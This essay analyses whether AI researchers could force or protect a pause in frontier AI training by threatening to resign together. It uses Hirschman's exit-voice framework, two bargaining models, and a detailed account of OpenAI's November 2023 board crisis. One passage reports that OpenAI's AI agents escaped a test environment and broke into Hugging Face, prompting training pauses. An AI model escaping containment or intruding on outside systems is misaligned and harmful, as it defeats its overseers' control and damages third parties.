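# Can AI researchers force or protect a pause by threatening to resign together?

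## What a threat to quit would have to achieve

Employees sometimes threaten to resign together unless their employer changes course, as doctors and nurses have done over pay and working conditions. Staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models could use the same tactic to get a pause, meaning a halt or a deliberate slowing of work on more capable models, by one company or by many. It is unusual for workers to want their employer to do less of its main business, but some senior people in the AI industry now do. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer.

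A researcher can risk threatening to quit because other employers would pay well for the same skills, but in AI those employers are mostly doing the same work. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So the field as a whole kept the labour of the three in five who moved from DeepMind to these direct rivals.

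A threat to quit is credible if the researchers making it would have reason to follow through when managers ignored it. A researcher's outside offer is the best job or funding they could get by leaving. A good outside offer makes the threat more credible, but it also makes it easier for the work to continue elsewhere. If nobody else wanted these researchers, quitting would take their work out of the field, but few could afford to quit, and managers would have little reason to believe the threat or worry about it.

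### Forcing a pause and protecting one

A threat to quit would force a pause if it made a company stop work it wanted to continue, and would protect a pause if it deterred a company from breaking one it had promised or begun.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training during an investigation. If OpenAI's managers had wanted to carry on after the breach, staff could have tried to force a pause by threatening to leave unless training stopped. If managers had instead promised to keep training off until an investigation ended, staff could have tried to protect the pause by threatening to leave if training restarted early.

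Forcing a pause looks harder than protecting one. Managers have to give up something they will keep wanting for as long as the pause lasts, so staff have to sustain the threat for just as long. Staff also have to define which training runs must stop and what would allow them to start again. If the company has promised a pause, it has already set these terms, and colleagues who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree that a company should keep its word. But a threat can protect a pause only if the company has made a promise and staff find out when it is broken. A company that expects its staff to enforce its promises may make fewer of them, or vaguer ones.

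What a threat would have to achieve also depends on how many companies are meant to stop. A company's managers can halt only their own training runs. Staff at OpenAI who wanted an industry-wide pause would be demanding something OpenAI could not deliver, though it could lobby for one or offer to stop if its rivals did. A pause at one company may still be worth having if the danger lies in a particular model, or if that company leads the field and the others need time to catch up. Catching up may not take long. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on tests of cyber skills. This suggests that if all the closed-model companies paused, open models would draw level on those skills in roughly six to seven months.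 It could take longer, because open developers may partly be following the closed ones and might slow down without them.

### Who threatens, and whom

A company with thousands of employees can spare nearly any one of them, so a lone resignation has its effect mostly through what outsiders learn from it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, for example, he publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

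Losing a team is different from losing one researcher, because the members can take their shared knowledge with them. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to launch a start-up called Discovery Loop. Two months earlier John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Nolan's sources attributed the run of departures from DeepMind to rival offers, sinking morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. The departures therefore do not look like protests over safety, but they do show how readily close colleagues leave together.

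Most of a company's staff can threaten to quit at once, as OpenAI's did in November 2023 to bring back a dismissed chief executive. Staff at several companies can also act together. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging both companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A joint threat to quit would need the same support across companies, but it would take much more courage than signing a petition.

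Researchers who threaten to quit have to address the threat to someone who can grant their demand. Managers decide which models to train. A board can in principle overrule or replace them, but formal power is not always held by the people an outsider would expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's public share offering document, concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares. On the same reading, founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission. If that is right, staff who want to stop a training run at Anthropic have to persuade the founders. Appealing to the trust instead might not work unless other employees sided with it.

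A government doesn't employ these people, so it loses nothing directly if they quit. But it can bind rival companies, which is why more than 1,200 employees and executives of competing labs addressed their July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to the US government (Fortune, 2026).

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving an organisation, here by resigning. Voice is trying to change it by complaint, petition, bargaining or protest. In one of Hirschman's examples, the teaching at a public school gets worse. The parents who care most about quality notice first, and those who can afford it move their children to a private school. The public school loses the parents who would have complained most, and it keeps getting worse. Loyalty is the attachment that makes members slower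 to leave and, for Hirschman, readier to speak up. For example, a parent who once went to the school might join the parents' committee instead of moving their child.

A threat to quit uses the possibility of exit to strengthen voice, and it works only while the people making it are still at the company. What happened to the school could happen to an AI company if its most worried researchers left one at a time, each for good reasons, until nobody remained to organise the rest. Managers also learn little from silent departures. People left DeepMind for so many different reasons that no manager could have inferred a demand from the number who left.

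The effect of loyalty is harder to predict. A researcher devoted to a company's mission may press it harder to live up to that mission, or may hold back for fear that damaging the company would let someone worse take the lead. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cited a single source for the claim that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. Such recruits would have less reason to organise a threat over safety, and less reason to stay if a rival paid more.

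### The industry in late 2026

Only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Chinese developers such as Z.ai, which made the open-weight model that led Epoch AI's cyber tests, are some months behind.

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. It used public information, so the true figure may be higher, and it left out managers, executives and non-technical staff. Far fewer people have the experience to train a frontier model. They move among companies that, according to Axios, compete for staff and customers while investing in one another and renting from the same cloud providers.

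The companies are also growing fast. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind since 2022. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. At least in headcount, a wave of resignations would start to shrink DeepMind or Meta well before Anthropic.

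Researchers who leave can start their own companies instead of joining existing ones. David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion in a first funding round for his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, expected the sale to make many of its staff millionaires, if not billionaires. Such wealth makes the puzzle a little easier to solve, because some researchers will soon be able to quit without needing another job.

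Executives who share the worry about speed still fear stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. A lab that carries on takes the lead if its rival pauses and avoids falling behind if its rival doesn't, but if both carry on, both end up worse off than if they had paused together. US labs and policymakers have the same fear about China. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling its investors much the same thing, that it will not slow down by itself and expects to lose to rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI.

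Anthropic's computing bills add to the pressure. Mowshowitz put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Epoch AI estimated that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that capacity serves customers, who would keep paying during a pause in training. The rest would sit idle unless the company found another use for it.

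Still, this fear can be exaggerated. OpenAI stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for anyone else, so a company can tolerate a short halt with an obvious cause. Executives say their companies could not withstand a long halt while rivals keep going. The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model. If a company would rather pause as long as everyone else did, it needs assurance that the others will pause, and staff at several companies could provide some of that assurance by making a joint commitment.

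### Four questions

A manager who receives a threat to quit and a colleague deciding whether to sign it both need to know four things: whether the signers would leave, whether enough of them would, what the employer would lose, and where the work would go afterwards.

Whether researchers would leave depends on their outside offers, what they would forfeit (shares they do not yet own outright, or for some a work visa), and how bad they think staying would be. Managers will discount a threat from people who would lose a fortune by quitting.

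The number of researchers needed depends on who they are. Ten people who run the main training effort may matter more than two hundred spread across the company. Each worried researcher may also hold back for fear of quitting alone. One way around this is a conditional pledge, a promise to resign that binds only once a stated number of others have made it. If that number is 300 and only 299 people sign, nobody has to resign.

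How much an employer would lose when a researcher quits depends on how well it could replace them with other people, computing power or AI. Anthropic named dependence on key staff as a risk to its business, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). But OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, which Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* put at about 12 new people a day. At that rate, hiring 500 replacements would take about six weeks, though they would lack the 500 leavers' knowledge. AI is also taking over some of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. Some researchers told Axios that they expect their bargaining power to shrink as this continues. If they are right, a threat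 that would sway an employer now might not work later.

Whether a threat does any good also depends on where the work goes. If managers give in, nobody leaves, but customers and investors may move to rivals that have not paused. If managers refuse, the staff leave, and some may join a developer that spends less on safety or accepts more risk. The researchers whose loss would hurt an employer most are usually the ones a rival would gain most by hiring. A threat from them is therefore the most likely to persuade managers but also, if it fails, the most likely to speed up a rival, unless they have agreed which developers they will not join.

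## When a threat to quit moves an employer

The idea for Hirschman's book came from the Nigerian railways. In the 1960s, lorries were carrying peanuts some 800 miles from northern Nigeria to the ports, although trains should have had a clear advantage in moving bulky goods that far. The railways stayed bad despite this competition. Hirschman argued that the customers who minded most had switched to lorries, leaving few people to complain, and that the lost revenue did not frighten managers because they could count on the state to cover it.

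The best-funded AI companies are a little like those railways. If a company is growing as fast as Anthropic, a few departures at a time will hardly affect its headcount, and it will hear less from those who leave.

But Hirschman also thought that members who can leave get better results when they complain, even though they are less willing to do the slow work of complaining. Loyalty can make them willing to complain before leaving. In his account, a threat to leave usually comes from someone who cares about the organisation and has tried everything else first. Someone with no attachment would have left already, and managers can ignore someone so attached that they would never leave.

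### Boycotts, and officials who did not resign

Hirschman placed the boycott between exit and voice. Boycotters don't just threaten to leave; they leave and promise to return if their conditions are met. He thought this suited customers who had no other supplier but could do without the product for a while. Some AI researchers are in a similar position, because they would not want to work for any of the rivals. They could refuse to work on one training run and offer to resume once managers met a stated condition. The company would lose their labour without a competitor gaining it, though managers could dismiss them.

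Hirschman also asked why American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War so rarely resigned in protest. He drew on an account by James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the government. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation, and colleagues came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel he had done his duty and let the others feel they had heard the opposing case. They could also discount his arguments because they knew beforehand what he would say. Hirschman thought officials like these overrated what they could achieve by staying, because even a tiny influence over so powerful a government seemed too valuable to give up. He concluded that for voice to be effective, a respected member often has to leave in public protest.

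Safety researchers at an AI company could end up in Ball's position, with managers consulting them and then overruling them. If everyone knows the researchers will stay, managers can overrule their objections and lose little more than the time spent hearing them.

### Harms that people cannot escape by leaving

Some organisations affect their former members as much as their present ones. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people whom the public school taught, whereas someone who switches to another make of car can stop caring about the first one. Hirschman called harmful effects that people can't escape by leaving "public evils", and his extreme case was the damage that the great powers could do to everybody.

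A catastrophe caused by AI would be a public evil in this sense. A researcher who resigns from OpenAI to teach mathematics stops helping to build the models but is no safer from them. So a worried researcher has a reason to stay and argue, and the reason gets stronger as the company gets more dangerous. Hirschman even said that when governments can do enormous damage, it may be useful for some of their more sensible officials to be too spineless to resign, because they will still be on the inside when the crisis comes. But they would need to find courage at that moment, and he suspected that governments usually have too much spinelessness rather than too little.

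People who leave an organisation that produces public evils still care what it does, so their real choice is whether to fight it from inside or from outside.

### What organised staff can win

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) uses a simple game to work out when the possibility of exit helps voice and when it hurts, a question Hirschman left open. Gehlbach writes about citizens and the leaders of a state, but he meant the model for any organisation whose members can leave, so the players could equally be staff and managers.

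In Gehlbach's model, managers choose a policy x between 0 and 1. For an AI company, 0 could stand for training at full speed and 1 for the complete pause that staff want. Staff get a payoff of x and managers get 1 − x. If the staff leave, they get qC and the managers get qL. Gehlbach assumes that qC and qL add up to less than 1, so there is always some policy that both sides prefer to a walkout.

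Staff move first by deciding whether to organise, which costs them w in time, trouble and risk. If they don't organise, managers make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The offer only has to match what staff would get by leaving, so the policy is qC. If they do organise, the two sides bargain and split evenly whatever they save by avoiding a walkout. That saving is 1 − qC − qL, so staff get their exit payoff plus half of it:

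x = qC + (1 − qC − qL)/2 = (1 + qC − qL)/2

Organising therefore gains staff (1 − qC − qL)/2, and it is worth doing if w is less than that.

The numbers below are illustrative. In the starting case, staff would get 0.3 by leaving, and managers would be left with 0.4. The other rows change one or both values.

| Situation | qC | qL | Policy if staff don't organise | Policy if they do | Organising pays if w is below |
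|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Staff get better outside offers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Departures hurt the company more | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| A rival hires the leavers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

If staff get better outside offers but their departures wouldn't hurt the company any more than before, they have more bargaining power when organised but less reason to organise, because managers already concede most of what they could win. If their departures would hurt the company more, organised staff also win more, and they have a stronger reason to organise. Gehlbach points to Russian workers in the 1990s, who often put up with months of unpaid wages. Many of them worked for the dominant employer in their town, which would lose little if they left, so they could expect little from bargaining.

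An offer from a direct rival changes both numbers, because the staff have somewhere good to go and the company loses people to a competitor. In the last row, the bargained policy rises from 0.45 to 0.65, while the incentive to organise stays at 0.15 because the two effects on it cancel out. Most AI researchers are in this row, which suggests that they could win a lot if they organised but are no more likely to organise than people who have worse offers and whose employers have less dangerous rivals.

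The model includes only one thing to bargain over, though, and a real company can also offer money. Managers who fear losing a researcher to a better-paid job can raise the researcher's pay and leave the training schedule unchanged. An outside offer can get managers to pause only if they believe the researcher would turn down the raise. So the staff with the most leverage over safety are those whom the company needs and who would not give up their safety demands for more pay.

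In this model, loyalty may make leaving more painful, which lowers qC, or make organising easier, which lowers w. Suppose, again for illustration, that organising costs 0.2 in the starting case. Staff don't organise, and they get 0.3. If loyalty then cuts their exit payoff from 0.3 to 0.1, they organise and bargain for 0.35, which leaves them 0.15 after the cost of organising. If loyalty instead halves that cost to 0.1, they bargain for 0.45 and keep 0.35. Loyalty to a company's mission therefore helps staff only if it makes organising easier, and otherwise it mostly lets managers offer them less.

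In the model, managers always gain by making it harder for staff to organise. It is less clear that they gain by making it harder to leave, because staff who cannot leave easily will settle for less but are also more likely to organise. The East German government used this to its advantage by pushing some of its loudest critics to emigrate while keeping protest dangerous for everyone else. A company could do something similar by encouraging its most vocal researchers to take jobs elsewhere.

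Nobody quits in Gehlbach's model. Managers know exactly what staff would get elsewhere and always offer enough to keep them, so a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. This result depends on two assumptions that Gehlbach calls unrealistic, that everyone knows everyone else's payoffs and that all staff are alike. He also assumes that staff will organise whenever they would benefit from it, which leaves out the problem of getting enough people to commit at the same time.

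### Offers too good to bargain over

People do quit in the model in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017). The model begins after a government has taken something from a citizen. For AI staff, the equivalent would be a company restarting a training run it had promised to keep paused.

The company has taken something worth 1 from its staff. Staff can leave and get E, stay quietly and get 0, or complain, which reduces their payoff by c whatever happens next. Managers can then give back what the company took or ignore the complaint. If they ignore it, staff decide whether to leave. Keeping the staff is worth L to the managers.

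Suppose that c is 0.2, E is 0.5 and L is 1.5, again as an illustration. We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. If managers ignore the complaint, staff can leave with 0.5 or stay with 0, so they leave. Managers can therefore foresee that ignoring the complaint would get them 1, the benefit of the training run without the staff. Giving in gets them 1.5, so they give in. Staff can foresee that too, so they expect speaking up to get them 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This is more than the 0.5 they would get by leaving at once, so they speak up and the run stops.

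Managers will give in only if staff would do better by leaving than by staying and accepting the loss (E above 0), and if managers value the staff more than what they took from them (L above 1). The second condition depends on who is threatening to quit. A company may need the people who run its largest training job but be able to spare the people who write its policy papers, even if the policy writers have good outside offers.

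If E rises to 0.9, managers would still give in, but staff would get only 0.8 by speaking up, so they leave without a word. They do this whenever E is above 1 − c. Clark, Golder and Golder use this to explain why rich parents who could force a public school to improve send their children to private schools instead. The most sought-after AI researchers may be in the same position. If a rival offers someone a fortune and their own team, arguing with their current managers about training runs may not seem worth the trouble, even if they would win.

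This is why outsiders can't conclude, when researchers quietly leave a company over safety, that the company would have refused them. Suppose L is only 0.8, so managers would rather lose the staff than stop the run. Staff with an E of 0.5 know they would lose the argument, so they leave at once. From outside, this looks the same as the case where E was 0.9, but in that case the managers would have given in if anyone had asked.

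Silence is just as hard to interpret. Staff may say nothing because they have nowhere else to work, or because managers avoid provoking them. Clark, Golder and Golder show the second possibility by adding an earlier move to their model, in which the government decides whether to take something from its citizens. A government that depends on citizens who can leave takes nothing. An AI company might likewise drop a risky plan because managers expect staff to revolt, and outsiders would see neither the plan nor the threat.

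All of this assumes that each side knows what the other would do. If managers are unsure whether staff would leave, even staff who would stay can gain by threatening to quit, because managers can't tell them from those who would go. On the model's payoffs, managers should give in when the chance that staff would leave, multiplied by L, is above 1. If L is 1.5, managers would have to put that chance above two in three, but if L is 5, anything above one in five is enough. So a threat from people the company badly needs can work even if managers think they are probably bluffing.

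Uncertainty about the managers has the opposite effect. Some staff who could have won will leave because they doubt that anyone would listen. Others will speak up, find that their managers never needed them, and then leave. Outsiders can at least learn more from the second group, who made a demand, than from people who leave quietly.

### Can staff who won't leave have any influence?

In both models, voice has force only because people can exit. Schoppa (2022), in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that this leaves out much of what voice does. Leaders often don't know what effect their decisions are having or how angry people are, and they can learn this from complaints. He borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wants to multiply the price of water by five. People can't stop buying water, but the dictator can double the price first, watch for early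 signs of protest, and back off long before anyone is strong enough to overthrow the government.

Schoppa also argues that people organise more readily when they can't get away. A sudden shock that nobody can escape gives everyone the same grievance at once, and people who have stayed in one place for years know and trust each other. He therefore expects leaders to respond both when leaving is very easy and when it is impossible. In between, leaving is too hard to make a good threat but still easy enough that few people bother to organise. Schoppa reached this conclusion by reasoning and calls for experiments and observational studies to test it.

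The objection is good, but Schoppa overstates it when he says that both models treat politics as a fight over a fixed total. In Gehlbach's model, a walkout reduces the total, which gives the two sides a reason to bargain. Gehlbach also acknowledges that his model leaves out private information and the difficulty of organising.

Hirschman (1980) made part of the same case himself in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, an article from 1974, where he admitted that his book had been too timid about voice. He had treated it as a chore, but the American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that people sometimes want to take part. Taking part in a campaign can be the next best thing to getting what it asks for. He expected this mostly where the public interest was at stake. If a food company's product starts to taste worse, customers buy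 another brand, but if it becomes a health hazard, some of them will campaign. A demand for an AI pause is closer to the health hazard, since it also concerns the public interest. In Gehlbach's terms, w can fall to zero or below, and then staff will organise however good their outside offers are.

Hirschman added that silent exit may not show that people are unhappy. If dissatisfied customers keep moving between equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The same could happen if worried researchers move from DeepMind to Anthropic and from Anthropic to OpenAI. Each company would keep getting applicants and have no reason to think anything was wrong.

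How much staff can do for a pause by raising concerns without threatening to quit depends on what managers don't yet know. If managers are about to train a model without realising that their own engineers think the containment is unsafe, telling them may be enough. If they know the risk and have accepted it because a rival is close behind, more information about how staff feel will help only by showing how many of them might leave.

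Many AI staff probably fall into Schoppa's weak middle. They could find other jobs, but they would lose unvested shares or have to sort out a visa. In *Valuing Exit Options*, Bednar (2006) found another problem with a middling exit option. In her model, the members of a federation enforce its rules by punishing cheats, which also hurts the members who carry out the punishment. A member that could manage tolerably outside the federation will leave rather than take part. The remaining members can then use only mild punishments, and cheating increases. In the simplest version of the model, halving the punishment doubles the amount that each member holds back.

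Suppose staff at three AI companies agreed to strike together if any of the three broke a shared pause. By Bednar's reasoning, the agreement would be weakest among people with decent jobs waiting elsewhere, who might take them rather than sit through a long strike. Bednar's remedy is for members to make leaving the union as unattractive as they can, provided that they are better off in a working union than outside it, but researchers who rely on threatening to quit could hardly do that.

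### When rivals take over the work

Both formal models assume that people who win a concession get its full value. They leave out a problem that matters a great deal in AI, which is that a pause at one company is worth less if its rivals do the paused work instead.

A simple extension of both models is to let s be the share of the paused work that rivals take over. Staff who want a pause for its effect on the world then get only 1 − s of its value. With Gehlbach's numbers, suppose that no rival is keen to hire the leavers, the bargained policy is 0.45, and rivals take over a fifth of the work. The field as a whole slows by 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. If an eager rival raises the bargained policy to 0.65 but also takes over 70% of the work, the field slows by only 0.65 × 0.3, or about 0.2. The staff win a bigger concession, but it does little more than half as much good. These shares are illustrative,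 like the other numbers. However, a rival that is keen to hire a company's researchers will usually also be keen to overtake it.

In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, winning is now worth 1 − s − c to the staff. If c is 0.2 and the outside offer, E, is worth 0.5, they will bargain only if s is below 0.3. Above that, they would take the outside offer even if they were certain that managers would give in.

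The value of s depends on what the pause is for. It is close to 0 if the aim is to stop one dangerous model, or if a researcher mainly wants to have no part in building something dangerous. If the aim is to slow the whole field, s could be close to 1, and it tends to grow the longer the pause lasts. It could also be negative if a pause by the leading company persuaded others to stop or left them with less to copy. A threat made at several companies at once lowers s, because the rivals who would have taken over the work have to pause too.

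Public evils affect the value of leaving, E, which should include whatever harm a researcher expects to do in the next job. Suppose that a rival's offer is worth 0.5 to a researcher in pay and interest, but the researcher thinks that working there would make a disaster more likely and counts this as a loss of 0.6. E is then −0.1, and the threat to leave for that job is not credible. A university post worth 0.2, with no such harm attached, would make the threat credible. Managers who know their staff well may therefore have more to fear from a researcher with a modest offer outside the industry than from one with a large offer from a company that the researcher distrusts.

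## OpenAI, November 2023: the threat that worked

In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to resign, and a day later they had most of what they wanted. It is the clearest success AI staff have had with this tactic. But they were demanding the return of their chief executive, not a pause, and they were threatening the directors whose job was to hold the company to its mission.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified that the founders had structured OpenAI to resist pressure from investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

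### Five days

On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were McCauley, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. They said publicly that they did so because Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them (quoted in O'Brien, 2023). They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, then head of research and now chief scientist, resigned that night.

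GeekWire reconstructed the next few days from court files. The directors had chosen Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and told her only the night before. Microsoft heard about the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By the end of the weekend, many employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too, according to an email from the Microsoft executive Kevin Scott.

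By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were waiting to file them when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

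The staff letter came out on Monday, and WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduced the text. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at the new subsidiary, where Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. They said they would do so "imminently" unless the current directors appointed two new lead independent directors, brought back Altman and Brockman, and all resigned.

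The number of signatures rose through the day. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported more than 500. The Decoder (2023) first reported about 650 out of 770 employees, then 730. By the end of Monday the count was 747, or 97% of the staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever had signed too, which meant demanding his own resignation from the board. The other three directors still refused to resign.

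The directors gave way on Tuesday, after a day of negotiating over who would replace them. Altman texted possible candidates to Nadella and other Microsoft executives, who rejected some of them. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, with a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

The staff got only part of what they demanded in the letter. D'Angelo kept his seat, neither Altman nor Brockman was on the new board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his dismissal. The directors negotiated because of the letter, and both sides then settled for less than they had first wanted.

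### Why the directors believed the threat

If OpenAI's staff resigned, they could go to Microsoft, which had the money and computers to let them carry on with the same work. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of taking them in at about $25 billion, including matching their pay and unvested shares, or roughly $32 million for each of the 770 employees. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had also offered to match their pay.

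Toner, who was on the board, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) also reports Nadella's account. He said that the staff were already planning to leave together, and that he wanted to help the board regain control of them and keep recruiters from hiring them away. Both accounts can be true. Scott's email supports Nadella on the order of events, since it describes staff promising to resign before Microsoft had announced anything, but Microsoft's offer still made those promises much easier to keep, whatever Nadella intended.

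The directors had nobody to replace the signers. Only 23 employees had not signed, too few to run ChatGPT, let alone train its successor. Anthropic had the closest thing to a replacement workforce. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that the directors had discussed merging the two companies and making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner called the merger worth considering among a set of difficult options. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled in a 2025 deposition that the talks were extremely brief and that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

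OpenAI was also short of money. It had lost $540 million in 2022, and Fortune (2023) doubted that it could keep operating without regular payments from Microsoft. So the company offering to hire OpenAI's staff was also funding its operations. Other investors had sided with the staff by Monday.

The demand was also easy to meet and to verify. The directors could reinstate Altman in an evening, and everyone would know at once whether they had.

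None of this would have moved directors who were prepared to see OpenAI collapse, and for a time they may have been. The signers accused them of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something similar. If OpenAI had simply collapsed, its research would at least have been interrupted. But once Microsoft offered to hire everyone, holding out would probably have led the same people to do the same work at an ordinary company with no nonprofit board above it. This is probably what Toner meant when she testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission.

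### Why people signed

Although 97% of the staff signed the letter, it is doubtful that it was a vote of confidence in Altman. Later testimony showed that some of the signers had serious complaints about him.

Sutskever had wanted D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner to dismiss Altman, and had sent them a 52-page memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified in May 2026 that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). The Observer reported that he called this a "Hail Mary". Murati also signed. She said in recorded testimony that Altman had told different people opposite things and had sometimes been deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

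Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of very advanced AI, told the jury that she had signed the threat to move to Microsoft because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up there. She expected Microsoft to care even less about safety, and hoped the threat would make the move unnecessary.

Money also mattered. Staff were selling shares to investors at a valuation of $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the sale would almost certainly fail unless Altman came back. But money cannot have been everyone's main reason. Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares at the time, according to the news site Sources, but he had put them at risk by helping to remove Altman, and he testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

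DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) and Sohail both repeat a Business Insider report in which some current and former employees, speaking anonymously, also said they had felt pushed to sign the letter. Most did not want to work at Microsoft, which they thought was slow and bureaucratic, and one called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". These accounts are second-hand, and nobody has shown how many people signed because of the pressure.

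Pressure to sign probably produced more of the later signatures than the earlier ones. When 650 people had signed, 120 had not. By the end only 23 had not, and it looked quite likely that Altman would return and be their boss again. The last hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what staff believed than the first five hundred.

It is impossible to know how many of the 747 would have gone to Microsoft, though the newsletter SemiAnalysis expected hundreds of technical staff to go. The threat could work even if the directors doubted that everyone would leave, because losing half the staff, including most of the senior researchers, would have put OpenAI in nearly as much trouble. As in the bargaining models, the directors could not tell who was bluffing, and testing the threat was too risky.

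### A botched dismissal or a safeguard overridden

On one reading, employees rescued their company from a badly handled decision. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour and then declined to explain why, even to staff. Toner acknowledged at the trial that they had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at their personnel files or consulted any investor. Sutskever still thought the dismissal justified, but he faulted his fellow directors for rushing, lacking experience and accepting poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella told the court that he never got a clear account of what Altman had done, and called the whole affair "amateur city". Employees saw two chief executives go in three days, with no reason they could check, so they had good grounds to doubt the directors.

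On the other reading, the staff helped to disable a safeguard when it was needed. The directors were there to overrule the chief executive if he put the mission at risk, and they could do that only if he told them the truth. Toner listed his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight among the board's concerns. McCauley said they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Much of their evidence came from his own senior colleagues. When the directors fired him, pressure from the staff and the largest investor got the decision reversed.

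Later events give this second reading some support. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. He had proposed mostly business leaders because, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had broken up both of its long-term safety teams, and several of their members had left. The new board may not have caused this, but OpenAI had less to fear from ignoring its directors after showing that it could replace most of them within five days.

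In a podcast interview that California Insider reported, Altman said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that its own kind of governance failure.

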